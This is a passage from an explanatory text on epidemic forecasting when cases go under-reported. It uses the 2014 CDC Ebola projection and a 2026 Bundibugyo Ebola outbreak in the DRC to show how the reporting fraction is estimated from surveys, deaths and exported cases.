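When the estimate of p is at a limit of its allowed range, ordinary standard errors are also unreliable. They are based on the fit getting worse on both sides of the best value, but the software has only searched one side. A forecaster can check whether this matters by moving the limit and refitting. If the forecast changes too, the data have not determined p.

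### The CDC's Ebola projection

In September 2014, the CDC published the best-known epidemic projection to include a correction for under-reporting. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, projected cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone with and without it:

| Date | Reported cases | Corrected for under-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
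| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |

The model was a spreadsheet that moved patients through incubation and illness. It used different risks of transmission for patients in treatment units, at home in safer settings, and at home without isolation. Meltzer and colleagues adjusted these risks, the share of patients in each setting, and the number of imported cases until the model matched the reported counts by eye.

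They estimated the correction separately from these quantities. They used the model to calculate how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have been occupying on 28 August, and compared the result with experts' estimates of the number in use. The experts' figure was about 2.5 times the model's, so they multiplied reported cases by 2.5 (equivalent to p = 0.4) and refitted the model. The comparison was for Liberia, but they applied the factor to Sierra Leone as well.

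The World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) lists 8,622 reported cases in Liberia and 10,518 in Sierra Leone by 25 January 2015, a total of 19,140. News coverage made the forecast's error look larger than it was. AP's *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* put the estimate at 65 times the outcome, but it compared 1.4 million reported and unreported cases with about 21,000 reported ones.

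A fair comparison needs either reported cases on both sides or corrected cases on both sides. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lowered the correction factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, which gives another estimate of the true total:

| Comparison | Projection | Outcome | Projection too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 550,000 | 19,140 | 29 |
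| All cases, if the factor was always 2.5 | 1.4 million | 47,900 | 29 |
| All cases, with the January 2015 factors | 1.4 million | 34,000 | 41 |
| All cases projected, reported cases observed | 1.4 million | 19,140 | 73 |

Most of the error therefore came from assuming that transmission would not change, which made the projection 29 times too high before any correction for under-reporting. If the January factors were right for the whole epidemic, the original correction multiplied that error by about 1.4. The extra error was probably smaller, because many of the cases dated from months when reporting was worse than in January.

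Counting doublings gives the same answer. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August. Reported cases had to double 7.6 times to reach 550,000, but they doubled 2.7 times. Multiplying by 2.5 to correct for under-reporting adds the equivalent of 1.3 doublings, however far ahead the projection goes. That is about 26 days of growth when cases double every 20 days.

The corrected projection stayed at about 2.5 times the uncorrected one throughout, because the shrinking susceptible population barely slowed the projected spread. The model did reduce new infections as fewer people remained susceptible, but even 1.4 million cases would have been only 13 percent of the two countries' population.

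However, the correction factor greatly changed the short-term estimate of beds. The projection for 30 September was 670 beds in use without the correction and 1,700 with it. If the experts were right about August, planners who ignored under-reporting would have provided far too few beds.

Keeping the same factor for five months was harder to justify. Meltzer and colleagues warned that the factor could change substantially over time and differ between regions, and that the experts might not have allowed for patients turned away from treatment units that were full. A forecaster still using 2.5 for Liberia in January would have estimated two thirds more current cases than one using CDC's new factor of 1.5.

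### Was it a forecast?

Meltzer and colleagues said that the January figures assumed no further interventions or changes in behaviour, and that the higher projections would become very unlikely if the planned measures went ahead. They also found that, in their model, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a lower risk of transmission by late December.

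Meltzer told Popular Science, in *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." The projection was also meant to prompt action. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, describes it as a worst case and says that it informed the decision to increase aid quickly. The review also cites an analysis estimating that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October.

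Aaron King, who led the paper on avoidable errors in outbreak modelling, said in Akst's *Study*, a news report, that the predictions were wrong partly because forecasters had used inappropriate methods. He also told AP that people lose confidence in public health when dire predictions don't come true. According to the Press Herald, Tom Frieden, then the CDC's director, denied that the agency had cried wolf and said it had been clear that the worst case probably wouldn't happen.

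The defence is right that a projection that assumes no further action can't be refuted by an outcome that followed a great deal of action. But this also means that nobody can check the projection, and it was a poor guide to what would happen. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate, yet the headline figure was for almost five months after their last data. The model did well over shorter periods. Its uncorrected estimates for 11 to 16 days ahead were about 9 percent too high in Liberia and 7 percent too low in Sierra Leone.

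Other forecasters also overestimated the epidemic, with or without a correction for under-reporting. The World Health Organization, which did not use the factor of 2.5, projected more than 20,000 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by early November. Popular Science put the real number at about 13,000. Chretien and co-authors reviewed 66 Ebola modelling papers and found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred.

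### Relearning the parameters in each phase

Forecasters can avoid carrying old values forward by re-estimating them whenever conditions change. Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021) did this for COVID-19 in *SUTRA*, using a model that separates detected from undetected infections. When a new variant or a change in restrictions alters the parameters, their method detects the change from daily new cases and estimates new values for the next forecast. They applied it to 32 countries and consider the parameter estimates robust.

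This approach does not fit a single β to the entire epidemic, so it should be less likely to attribute the effect of a lockdown to the depletion of susceptible people. But it can estimate the new values only from counts that arrive after the change. A forecast made the day before a lockdown, or in the first days of a new variant, will still use the old values.

A good fit in each phase does not show that the estimates of undetected infections are right. If the model's estimate of the detected share doubles between two phases, the cause could be better testing or a fall in the number of people exposed to the virus. The parameters of the SAPHIRE model for India could also change between periods, but its estimates of undetected infections still depended heavily on the modellers' assumptions about the first few weeks.

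This ambiguity matters for forecasts of the peak or of a second wave, because they depend on how many people can still catch the disease. It may not affect forecasts of next week's cases, as long as the new phase continues.

### Warning signs

Fitting the reporting fraction p can make forecasts worse when the likelihood profile is flat, meaning that a wide range of values fit the data almost equally well. The values of p whose best log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the maximum form an approximate 95 percent interval. If this interval runs from 0.05 to 1, a forecast should be made at each end. If the two forecasts are similar, the uncertainty about p does no harm for that particular target, but if they differ, the best fit should not be published alone.

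The profile has to come from new cases per day or week, because cumulative counts can make it misleadingly narrow. When King and colleagues profiled R0 for Ebola, the best estimates from the two kinds of data differed little, but the profiles from cumulative counts were narrower.

In a Bayesian fit, the forecaster can check for a strong correlation between p and β by plotting log p against log β for all the sampled values. If the points lie close to a line, the counts determine a combination of the two but not each one separately. With a correlation of 0.95, learning β exactly from another source would cut the standard deviation of log p by about two thirds, since √(1 − 0.95²) is 0.31.

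Whether p and β rise together or move in opposite directions helps to identify the missing information. When prior immunity is unknown, the counts determine β/p, so p and β rise together. When the infectious period is unknown, a higher β usually goes with a lower p, as in the fits to New York City's first cases. The same happens when a slowdown could be due to either depletion or a lower β. A weak correlation doesn't show that p is right, because a model with a fixed β and a fixed infectious period can give a precise p that is entirely wrong.

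**Estimates may jump at each refit.** The collapse of k in the combined Ebola model is an extreme example, since nothing happened in September 2014 that could have removed more than 99 percent of the people at risk. A new estimate should usually fall inside the previous one's interval. If it repeatedly falls outside, either the intervals are too narrow or the fit is compensating for a change that the model doesn't include.

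A fitted model can produce simulated epidemics that don't resemble the real one. King and colleagues fitted a model with random variation to weekly Ebola cases from a World Health Organization report of 1 October 2014. They then simulated 500 epidemics and measured how closely each week's count followed the previous week's. In Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the real counts were much smoother from week to week than those in almost all the simulations. Sierra Leone's counts were more like the model's, although a stricter test raised doubts there too.

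King and colleagues suspected that the virus was moving between local hotspots, which a model of one well-mixed population can't represent. Eisenberg and colleagues' k fell sharply in Guinea, Liberia and the combined data once they included September's cases, but stayed high in Sierra Leone. The simulation check would therefore have flagged a problem in the same places on the same date, without anyone having to wait to see how accurate the forecasts were.

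## Which outside data can settle the fraction during an outbreak?

An antibody survey of randomly chosen people can settle the reporting fraction, p, once at least a few percent of the population has had the disease. Before then, forecasters usually have to estimate p from deaths, or from infected travellers who turn up in places with better detection. These estimates are much rougher. A month after the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, they still left p uncertain by a factor of more than three.

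### Surveys

Suppose a population of N has K reported cases, and a survey shows that a share s of people have had the disease. Then:

p = K/(s × N)

Blood tests make mistakes, so s is not simply the share of people who test positive, m. A test's sensitivity is the share of past infections that it detects, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative. The usual correction is:

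s = (m + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a city of one million has 10,000 reported cases, and 12 percent of the sample test positive on a test with 90 percent sensitivity. If the test's specificity is 99 percent, s is 12.4 percent and p is 0.08. If its specificity is 95 percent, s is 8.2 percent and p is 0.12. Both specificities are realistic. *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance* (Pant, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives 95 to 99 percent as the range for COVID-19 tests. The problem gets worse when few people have had the disease. If the true share is 1 percent, a test with 95 percent specificity produces more than five false positives for every true positive.

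Antibodies take a week or more to appear and can fade within months, and both effects make s too low and p too high. A survey also misses people who died, which matters little for influenza but a great deal for Ebola.

Random tests for the infection itself measure p in the present instead of over the whole outbreak. If a share v of people test positive today, and an infected person tests positive for D days on average, about v × N/D people catch the disease each day. With c new reports a day:

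p = c × D/(v × N)

If 1 percent of the city tests positive, D is 10 days and there are 100 reports a day, then about 1,000 people catch the disease each day and p is 0.1. If D is really 14 days, p is 0.14. The formula applies to steady infections. When infections are growing, it underestimates new infections and overestimates p. With growth of 0.05 per day, the true p in this example would be 0.07 or 0.08, ignoring reporting delays. The sample also has to be large, as Bergström, Favero and Britton's simulated survey at the peak showed.

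### Deaths

Health authorities often miss fewer deaths than infections. If f is the share of cases that are fatal, d is the delay between falling ill and dying, and r is the growth rate, then:

cases so far ≈ (deaths so far/f) × exp(r × d)

Dividing by f gives the number of people who had fallen ill by d days ago, and the exponential adds those who have fallen ill since.

By 16 May 2026, the DRC had reported 88 deaths and 336 suspected cases of Ebola, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026). Suppose that a third of cases are fatal, that people die 10 days after falling ill and that cases double every 14 days. Then 88 deaths imply 264 cases by 6 May. Ten more days of growth multiply this by 1.64, giving about 430 cases by 16 May and a p of 336/430, or 0.78. Changing one input at a time gives:

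| Change | Cases by 16 May | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 0.78 |
| Cases double every 7 days | 710 | 0.47 |
| A quarter of cases are fatal | 580 | 0.58 |
| The record includes only half of all deaths | 870 | 0.39 |

All three changes together give about 1,900 cases and a p of 0.18.

The most common errors make p too high. Missing deaths raise it directly. An f from earlier outbreaks also raises it if those outbreaks' records left out mild cases, because the disease then looks deadlier than it is and each death seems to represent fewer infections. Pant and colleagues similarly object that corrections using hospital admissions or deaths rely on ratios that themselves come from incomplete counts.

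### Exported cases

Suppose T people a day travel abroad from a population of M, and health workers detect an infection D days after it begins. If infected people travel as often as everyone else and stay abroad long enough, each has a chance of about D × T/M of becoming a case abroad. If E such cases have appeared, then:

cases in the source population ≈ E × M/(T × D)

This method needs no testing in the source population. But its estimate of infections is too low if the destination misses some infected arrivals, and too high if people travel because they are ill. The counts are also tiny, and with three exported cases, chance alone makes the upper limit of the 95 percent interval about ten times the lower limit.

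### Putting the estimate into the fit

The simplest way to use an outside estimate is as a prior. If the evidence gives a 90 percent interval for p from 0.10 to 0.34, a forecaster can give log p a normal prior with mean log 0.18 and standard deviation 0.375. The fit adds the logarithm of this prior to the log-likelihood of the case counts. While the epidemic is growing, fitting barely changes the estimate of p. The forecast then includes the uncertainty in the outside evidence. The prior should not come from an analysis of the same case counts, because the fit would use them twice.

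Alternatively, the forecaster can fit the outside data alongside the cases. For a survey of n people, the model predicts the share s who have had the disease, and the number who test positive follows a binomial distribution with probability:

sensitivity × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s)

For deaths, the model predicts:

expected deaths per day = q × f × (new cases d days earlier)

Here q is the share of deaths that are recorded. The fit adds the log-likelihoods from every data source, so a single modelled epidemic has to match all the data.

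In the growth phase, cases and deaths together determine only the ratio p/(q × f), not p itself. If there were twice as many infections, halving both p and q × f would fit both series equally well. The forecaster therefore needs outside knowledge of f and q to estimate p. A survey of randomly chosen people is more useful because the forecaster knows how many people were tested and how the sample was drawn.

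### One survey in a simulated epidemic

Pant and colleagues measured how much a single antibody survey helps. They simulated an SIR epidemic in a population of one million, with nobody immune at the start, β = 0.2 per day and γ = 0.1 per day (R0 = 2).

They first multiplied the curve of infectious people by a constant to represent under-detection, then fitted an SIR model that treated the result as complete. With only one infection in 50 detected, the fitted curve was within 2 percent of the data, but the estimates were wrong by about 1,000 percent for γ, 500 percent for β and 50 percent for R0.

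Those errors correspond to a γ of about 1.1, which means an infectious period of less than a day, and a β of about 1.2. The Ontario scarlet fever fits show the same trade-off. The 1,000 percent figure therefore applies to fits that leave γ free. If Pant and colleagues had fixed γ at its true value, the model could not have matched the whole wave, and the poor fit would have made the problem visible.

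They then added p to the model and used algebra software to prove that case counts determine γ and the ratio β/p, but not β or p separately. Bergström, Favero and Britton had already proved a closely related result. A short calculation shows why it holds. Multiply β and p by any number a, and divide S and I by a:

new infections = βSI/N becomes (aβ)(S/a)(I/a)/N, which is 1/a of the original

reports = p × new infections, which stays the same

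The flows into and out of I shrink by the same factor as I, so the equations still hold. The people removed from S and I are counted as already immune, as in the two matching epidemics that Bergström and colleagues compared. The current reproduction number also stays the same, because a cancels out of β × S. Pant and colleagues conclude that case counts alone can be enough to judge whether an outbreak is growing, but not to estimate its size.

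The ambiguity comes entirely from prior immunity. When Pant and colleagues fitted cases alone, the fitted epidemics all erred in the same direction because nobody in the true epidemic was immune and *a* could only be greater than 1.

An antibody survey measures S, which determines a. In fits to noise-free data, more than 1,000 searches from random starting points found very different epidemics that matched the case curve perfectly. Adding one survey at any point in the outbreak brought the solutions close to the truth. Without case counts, one survey was not enough, but three, taken early, at the peak and late, could reconstruct the epidemic.

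Pant and colleagues then added random noise to the data, with a standard deviation of 10 or 40 percent for the case counts and 10 percent for the survey's estimate of S. Fitting the survey together with case counts that had 40 percent noise gave much narrower and more accurate estimates of β, p, the peak and the final size than fitting case counts alone with 10 percent noise. Estimates of γ hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

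Bias in the survey distorted the fit more than noise did. When the survey understated the share of people infected by 10 to 30 percent, the fitted epidemic differed from the true one, and the difference grew with the survey's error.

These fits used case counts from the entire wave, with a constant p and a known N. Pant and colleagues do not establish how much a survey would help before the peak, when forecasters most need it. They estimate that 1,000 tests, costing about $69,000, would be enough for a city of one million if more than 2 percent of its people have had the disease. A rare disease such as Ebola may never infect that large a share of a population.

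### The first estimates for Ebola in the DRC

The DRC declared its outbreak on 15 May 2026. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola virus, and no vaccine against it had approval. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), a team from Imperial College London, the World Health Organization (WHO) and Congolese and Ugandan institutions, estimated its size from deaths and, separately, from cases exported to Uganda:

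| Data up to | Suspected cases | Deaths | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 336 | 88 | 400–800 |
| 20 May | 516 | 131 | 400–900 |

They could not exclude more than 1,000 cases on either date.

The value of p depends on which count is used. If the true number of cases was 400 to 900, the 516 suspected cases put p between 0.57 and 1.3. It can exceed 1 because some people with suspected Ebola have other illnesses. Laboratories in Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, had confirmed only eight cases from 13 samples, and using that count makes p 1 or 2 percent. If 8 in every 13 suspected cases were really Ebola, there would have been about 320, and p would have been between 0.35 and 0.8, but 13 samples are far too few to rely on.

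McCabe and colleagues thought the agreement between their two methods strengthened the case for substantial under-detection. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), at the University of Oxford, later re-examined the first three cases that Uganda confirmed in travellers from the DRC. Their paper, *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, suggests the agreement was partly luck.

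About 1,871 people a day travelled to Uganda from Ituri, which has 4.39 million inhabitants. If detection takes 15 days and everyone stays in Uganda long enough, the formula gives 3 × 4,392,200/(1,871 × 15), or about 470 cases. But most trips across this border are short. In a survey from March 2020, 64.7 percent lasted less than a day, 25.9 percent lasted up to a week and 9.4 percent lasted longer. A person on a four-day trip becomes a Ugandan case only if detection happens to fall within those four days. Taking half a day for the shortest trips and 15 days for the longest, the average window is:

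0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 15 ≈ 2.8 days

Replacing 15 days with 2.8 makes the estimate more than five times as large.

The reason for travelling has the opposite effect. All 15 cases imported into Uganda and confirmed by 21 June were Congolese people who had come for medical care. They were more likely to travel because they were ill, which violates the method's main assumption. If they are left out, there were no exported cases at all, and the method can give only an upper limit:

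| Assumption | Estimated cases in Ituri (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays long enough for detection | 460 (114–1,193) |
| Trips as short as in the border survey | 2,515 (626–6,523) |
| Short trips, and travellers seeking care left out | 0 (0–1,610) |

The original estimate of several hundred cases is still possible, since it is below the upper limit of 1,610. It did not account for the short trips or the search for care, and these errors partly cancel each other out.

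Other inputs are uncertain too. People who live near the border probably cross it far more often than those in the rest of Ituri, so the right source population may be much smaller. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* notes that the border officially closed in May 2026. With fewer travellers, each exported case would represent more infections. Epistorm, a modelling group led by Northeastern University, also allowed for infected travellers whom the destination doesn't detect. Four exported cases had been detected by the time of its report. If destinations detected only half of such cases, the real number would be eight, and the estimated size of the outbreak would double.

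### Combining the data

Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, fitted one model to several series: suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in the DRC, and exported cases and deaths in Uganda. The model estimates infections over time together with reporting rates, the fatality ratio and the reproduction number. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, gives these results for 13 June:

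| Quantity | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Infections so far | 2,321–8,011 |
| Infections per confirmed case | 3.0–10.2 |
| Share of cases that are fatal | 0.28–0.61 |
| R0 | 1.29–3.06 |

With 782 confirmed cases, p was between 0.10 and 0.34. The interval is wide despite the many series in the model, because each one misses an unknown share of cases or deaths. ECDC warns that the results depend largely on the assumed inputs, and that later official reports revise earlier figures.

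The same review puts the earlier Imperial estimate at 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported number. This ratio is not comparable with Epiforecasts' ratio, because it divides 400 to 800 by the 336 suspected cases, whereas Epiforecasts' uses confirmed cases. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that detection became much worse between May and June.

Uncertainty about deaths also affects long-range projections. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, projected the outbreak for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By 24 May the DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so they ran the model with 50, 100 and 200 deaths by that date. If 70 percent of patients went into isolation, the chance of at least 10,000 cases by 22 August was about 6 percent with 50 deaths and 42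 percent with 200.

Quadrupling the number of deaths also moved the estimated start of the outbreak three weeks earlier, from 19 February to 29 January. A larger hidden outbreak resembles one that began earlier. The correction for under-reporting in the 2014 Ebola projection had the same effect.

### Has p changed since June?

Officials have since given two more estimates. In July, WHO's emergencies director, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said that WHO modelling put the outbreak at two to four times the known number of cases, or more (The Jordan Times, *DRC Ebola outbreak two to four times bigger than official scale*, 2026). In August, Africa CDC said that 30 to 40 percent of cases were being detected, drawing on modelling by the DRC's National Institute of Biomedical Research, Imperial College London and others. Xinhua reports that the agency estimated the true total at 10,000 to 15,000 cases.

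| Date | Source | Confirmed cases | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Epiforecasts | 782 | 0.10–0.34 |
| 14 July | WHO | about 1,960 | 0.25–0.50 |
| 20 August | Africa CDC, from its estimated total | 5,105 | 0.34–0.51 |

Africa CDC's two figures do not quite match, since 30 to 40 percent detection would imply about 13,000 to 17,000 cases.

The table is weak evidence that p rose, because the ranges overlap and the methods differ. If p did rise from 0.2 in June to 0.4 in August, infections grew about 3.3-fold while reported cases grew 6.5-fold, and a forecaster who assumed a constant p would have greatly overestimated the growth in infections.

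Ihekweazu also thought that detection was improving. He called a day with more than 80 confirmed cases good news and "a sign of a maturing response". He may be right, because laboratory capacity had expanded greatly. But the record number of cases could also have occurred if p had stayed the same and the virus was spreading faster, and Ihekweazu said in the same briefing that the outbreak was growing faster than any previous Ebola outbreak.

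Contact tracing gives a rough check on the reporting fraction. According to Xinhua, fewer than 40 percent of cases had a known link to a confirmed case. If a share p of infected people are detected, and investigators always find the link from a case to a detected source, then a share p of cases will have a known link. Investigators miss some links, which would make the true p higher than the share of cases with a known link, but people infected by a known case are more likely to be tested, which would make it lower.

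In August, Africa CDC gave two other reasons for low detection, according to Health Policy Watch. Bundibugyo virus causes milder symptoms without the bleeding people associate with Ebola, and health workers had traced only about 16 percent of the contacts of confirmed cases.

Africa CDC's figure seems to be the latest published estimate of the detected share. The case count has more than doubled since then. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. If 30 to 40 percent detection still applied, there would have been 31,000 to 42,000 infections. Earlier totals from WHO's notices for 12 August, 7 September and 17 November show how the counts have changed:

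| Period | New confirmed cases per day | New deaths per 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August to 7 September | 80 | 52 |
| 7 September to 17 November | 68 | 50 |
| 17 November to 2 December | 62 | 57 |

Reported cases have fallen slowly since the summer. Infections may have fallen too, but WHO describes rising insecurity that hampers surveillance, so infections may instead have kept growing while the reporting fraction p fell. We can't tell which happened from the reported cases alone.

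Recorded deaths give an upper limit on the reporting fraction p if the fatality ratio is known. If a third of infections are fatal, the recorded ratio of about 50 deaths per 100 cases means that a death is 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as an infection. No more than 100% of deaths can be recorded, so p can't be above about 0.67. If p were 0.35, roughly half of all deaths would be missing from the record. If half of infections are fatal, which is within Epiforecasts' range, the recorded deaths don't limit p.

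Many deaths seem to be missing from the official count. Daily Sabah's *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026), a Reuters report of 24 November, describes gravediggers in Bunia who had buried far more people than the official Ebola records account for. WHO also found that 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before 17 November took place outside treatment centres. Dividing confirmed deaths by a fatality ratio would therefore underestimate infections and overestimate p.

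### Why the case curve cannot help

Even the highest estimates leave nearly everyone susceptible. Ituri and the neighbouring province of Nord Kivu account for more than 90 percent of recent cases and have about 13.4 million inhabitants in Kim and colleagues' figures. The table applies several values of p to the 12,550 cases confirmed by 2 December. The lowest comes from the top of Epiforecasts' range in June, 10.2 infections per confirmed case:

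| p | Infections so far | Share of both provinces | Share if all were in Ituri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31,000 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 42,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.098 | 128,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

If 1 percent of the population has had the disease, having fewer susceptible people lowers a reproduction number of 1.20 only to about 1.19. Safer burials or quicker isolation could easily change it more, so we cannot estimate a constant reporting fraction, p, from the case curve. Mooring and colleagues left immunity after infection out of their three-month projections for the same reason.

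Depletion of susceptible people could be greater within the families and villages that the virus has hit hardest. But then we could use the case counts to estimate only the reporting fraction p multiplied by the size of those groups, and nobody knows how large those groups are.

A short-range forecast of reported cases does not require knowing p either. At 62 reports a day, the next four weeks would bring about 1,700 more. That represents 4,300 new infections if p is 0.4 and 17,000 if it is 0.1, but even the larger number is only 0.13 percent of the two provinces' population. Two forecasters using these two values of p would therefore publish almost the same forecast of reported cases, but they would differ by a factor of four on the size of the outbreak, and so on how many people need treatment or safe burial. A *change* in p, however, would directly affect next week's reports.

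### Slowing growth in June and July

A preprint posted in August 2026 shows that a slowdown in this outbreak could be misleading. The doubling time of confirmed cases lengthened from 8.9 days in early June to 25.1 days in early July. The preprint then fitted a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. In a rolling-origin test, forecasts for 14 July made from four earlier dates were all too low, by 27 percent from the earliest date and 6 percent from the latest.

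The preprint's projections for mid-January 2027 were also too low. The Gompertz curve gave about 3,900 confirmed cases, but the DRC passed that total before 12 August. By 17 November, the count had passed even the highest projection, 10,839 cases, which assumed only that new cases would continue at the early-July rate.

The preprint did not estimate the reporting fraction, p. A model with a constant transmission rate, β, would have had to attribute the same slowdown to depletion of susceptible people, as the 2014 Ebola fits did. If reaching the Gompertz ceiling of about 3,950 cases had meant that everyone in Ituri and Nord Kivu had been infected, p would have been 0.0003. The 2,073 cases confirmed by 14 July would then have meant 7 million infections and, if a third were fatal, more than 2 million deaths.
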